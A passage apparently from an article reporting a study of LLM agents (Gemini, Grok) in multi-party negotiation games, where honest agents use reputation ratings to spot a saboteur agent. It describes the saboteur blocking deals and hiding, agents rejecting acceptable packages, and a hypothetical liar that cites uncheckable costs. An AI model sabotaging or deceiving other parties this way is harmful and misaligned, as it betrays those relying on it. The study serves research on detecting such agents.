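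Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of producing the ratings. A model could choose its own criteria, or it could follow a fixed list of measures, such as how often a party's refusal had sunk a deal. In the third method, adapted from an established reputation system, the model only counted good and bad behaviour, and a formula did the rest. Keeping a commitment counted as good, and raising a new objection without explanation after the others had met the old one counted as bad. If $g$ is the fraction of a party's counted acts that were good in the latest game, its running totals of good and bad evidence become

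$$G' = 0.9\,G + g, \qquad B' = 0.9\,B + (1 - g)$$

and its trust rating is

$$\frac{G' + 1}{G' + B' + 2}$$

Both totals start at zero. A party with three good acts for every bad one gets a rating of 0.58 after one game and 0.62 after two, and the rating slowly approaches 0.71. The factor of 0.9 makes old behaviour count for less, so a party can recover from a bad start.

The detailed tests used Gemini and Grok with reasoning, because the other models either agreed in almost every game or accepted too many bad deals. By the fifth game, honest parties rated the saboteur below everyone else in 82.5–100% of assessments, depending on the model and method.

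Knowing who the saboteur was did not reliably produce more deals. Agreement did not rise significantly for either model when the parties saw only their ratings, but it rose more when the instructions also explained how to interpret the ratings and use them in proposals and votes. The table shows the results when the models chose their own criteria.

| Model and honest parties | No ratings | Ratings only | Ratings and advice |
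|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45% | 68.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

The largest gain was 23 percentage points, for Grok with one hard bargainer. To test whether the advice alone caused this gain, Sarker and colleagues gave it to parties whose ratings were meaningless. In this setting, Grok reached agreement in 49% of games when every rating stayed at 0.5 and in 55.5% when the ratings were random. Real ratings therefore mattered, but the advice may account for some of the 23 points. Agreement was ten points higher with random ratings than with no ratings, though this difference was not statistically significant.

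Another test examined whether the advice helped by improving the ratings or by improving how the parties used them. Grok received the advice along with the ratings it had formed without advice. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the rating method. The earlier ratings therefore already contained useful information that the parties had not acted on.

The parties' private reasoning shows that many games failed after an honest party proposed a package that all four honest parties could accept, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with ratings and up to 48% of Grok's. One party turned down a package worth 77 points to it in the hope of getting 92, although no honest party's minimum was above 70.

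These hard bargainers usually identified the saboteur, but they recognized in only 0.8% of such cases that the saboteur's refusal had made their own vote decisive. Some concluded instead that the deal would fail whatever they did. With advice, Grok more often reasoned that it should settle with the parties it trusted because the saboteur would keep blocking. Gemini ignored or overrode its ratings in 74–94% of these decisive refusals, which may be why advice helped it less.

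A reputation system can also punish honest parties for being tough. When Gemini used the fixed list of measures, most of the proposals that voters distrusted came from honest hard bargainers, not from the saboteur. The game did not include a liar seeking a deal on better terms. Such a liar would be even harder to distinguish from honest hard bargainers, because it would accept good offers and explain its refusals with costs that nobody could check.

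How well the saboteur hides also depends on the model playing it. When the honest parties chose their own criteria and had advice, they identified a Gemini saboteur in 97–99% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89–96%. Honest Grok parties with two hard bargainers reached agreement 58.5% of the time against the Gemini saboteur and 53.5% against a Grok saboteur.
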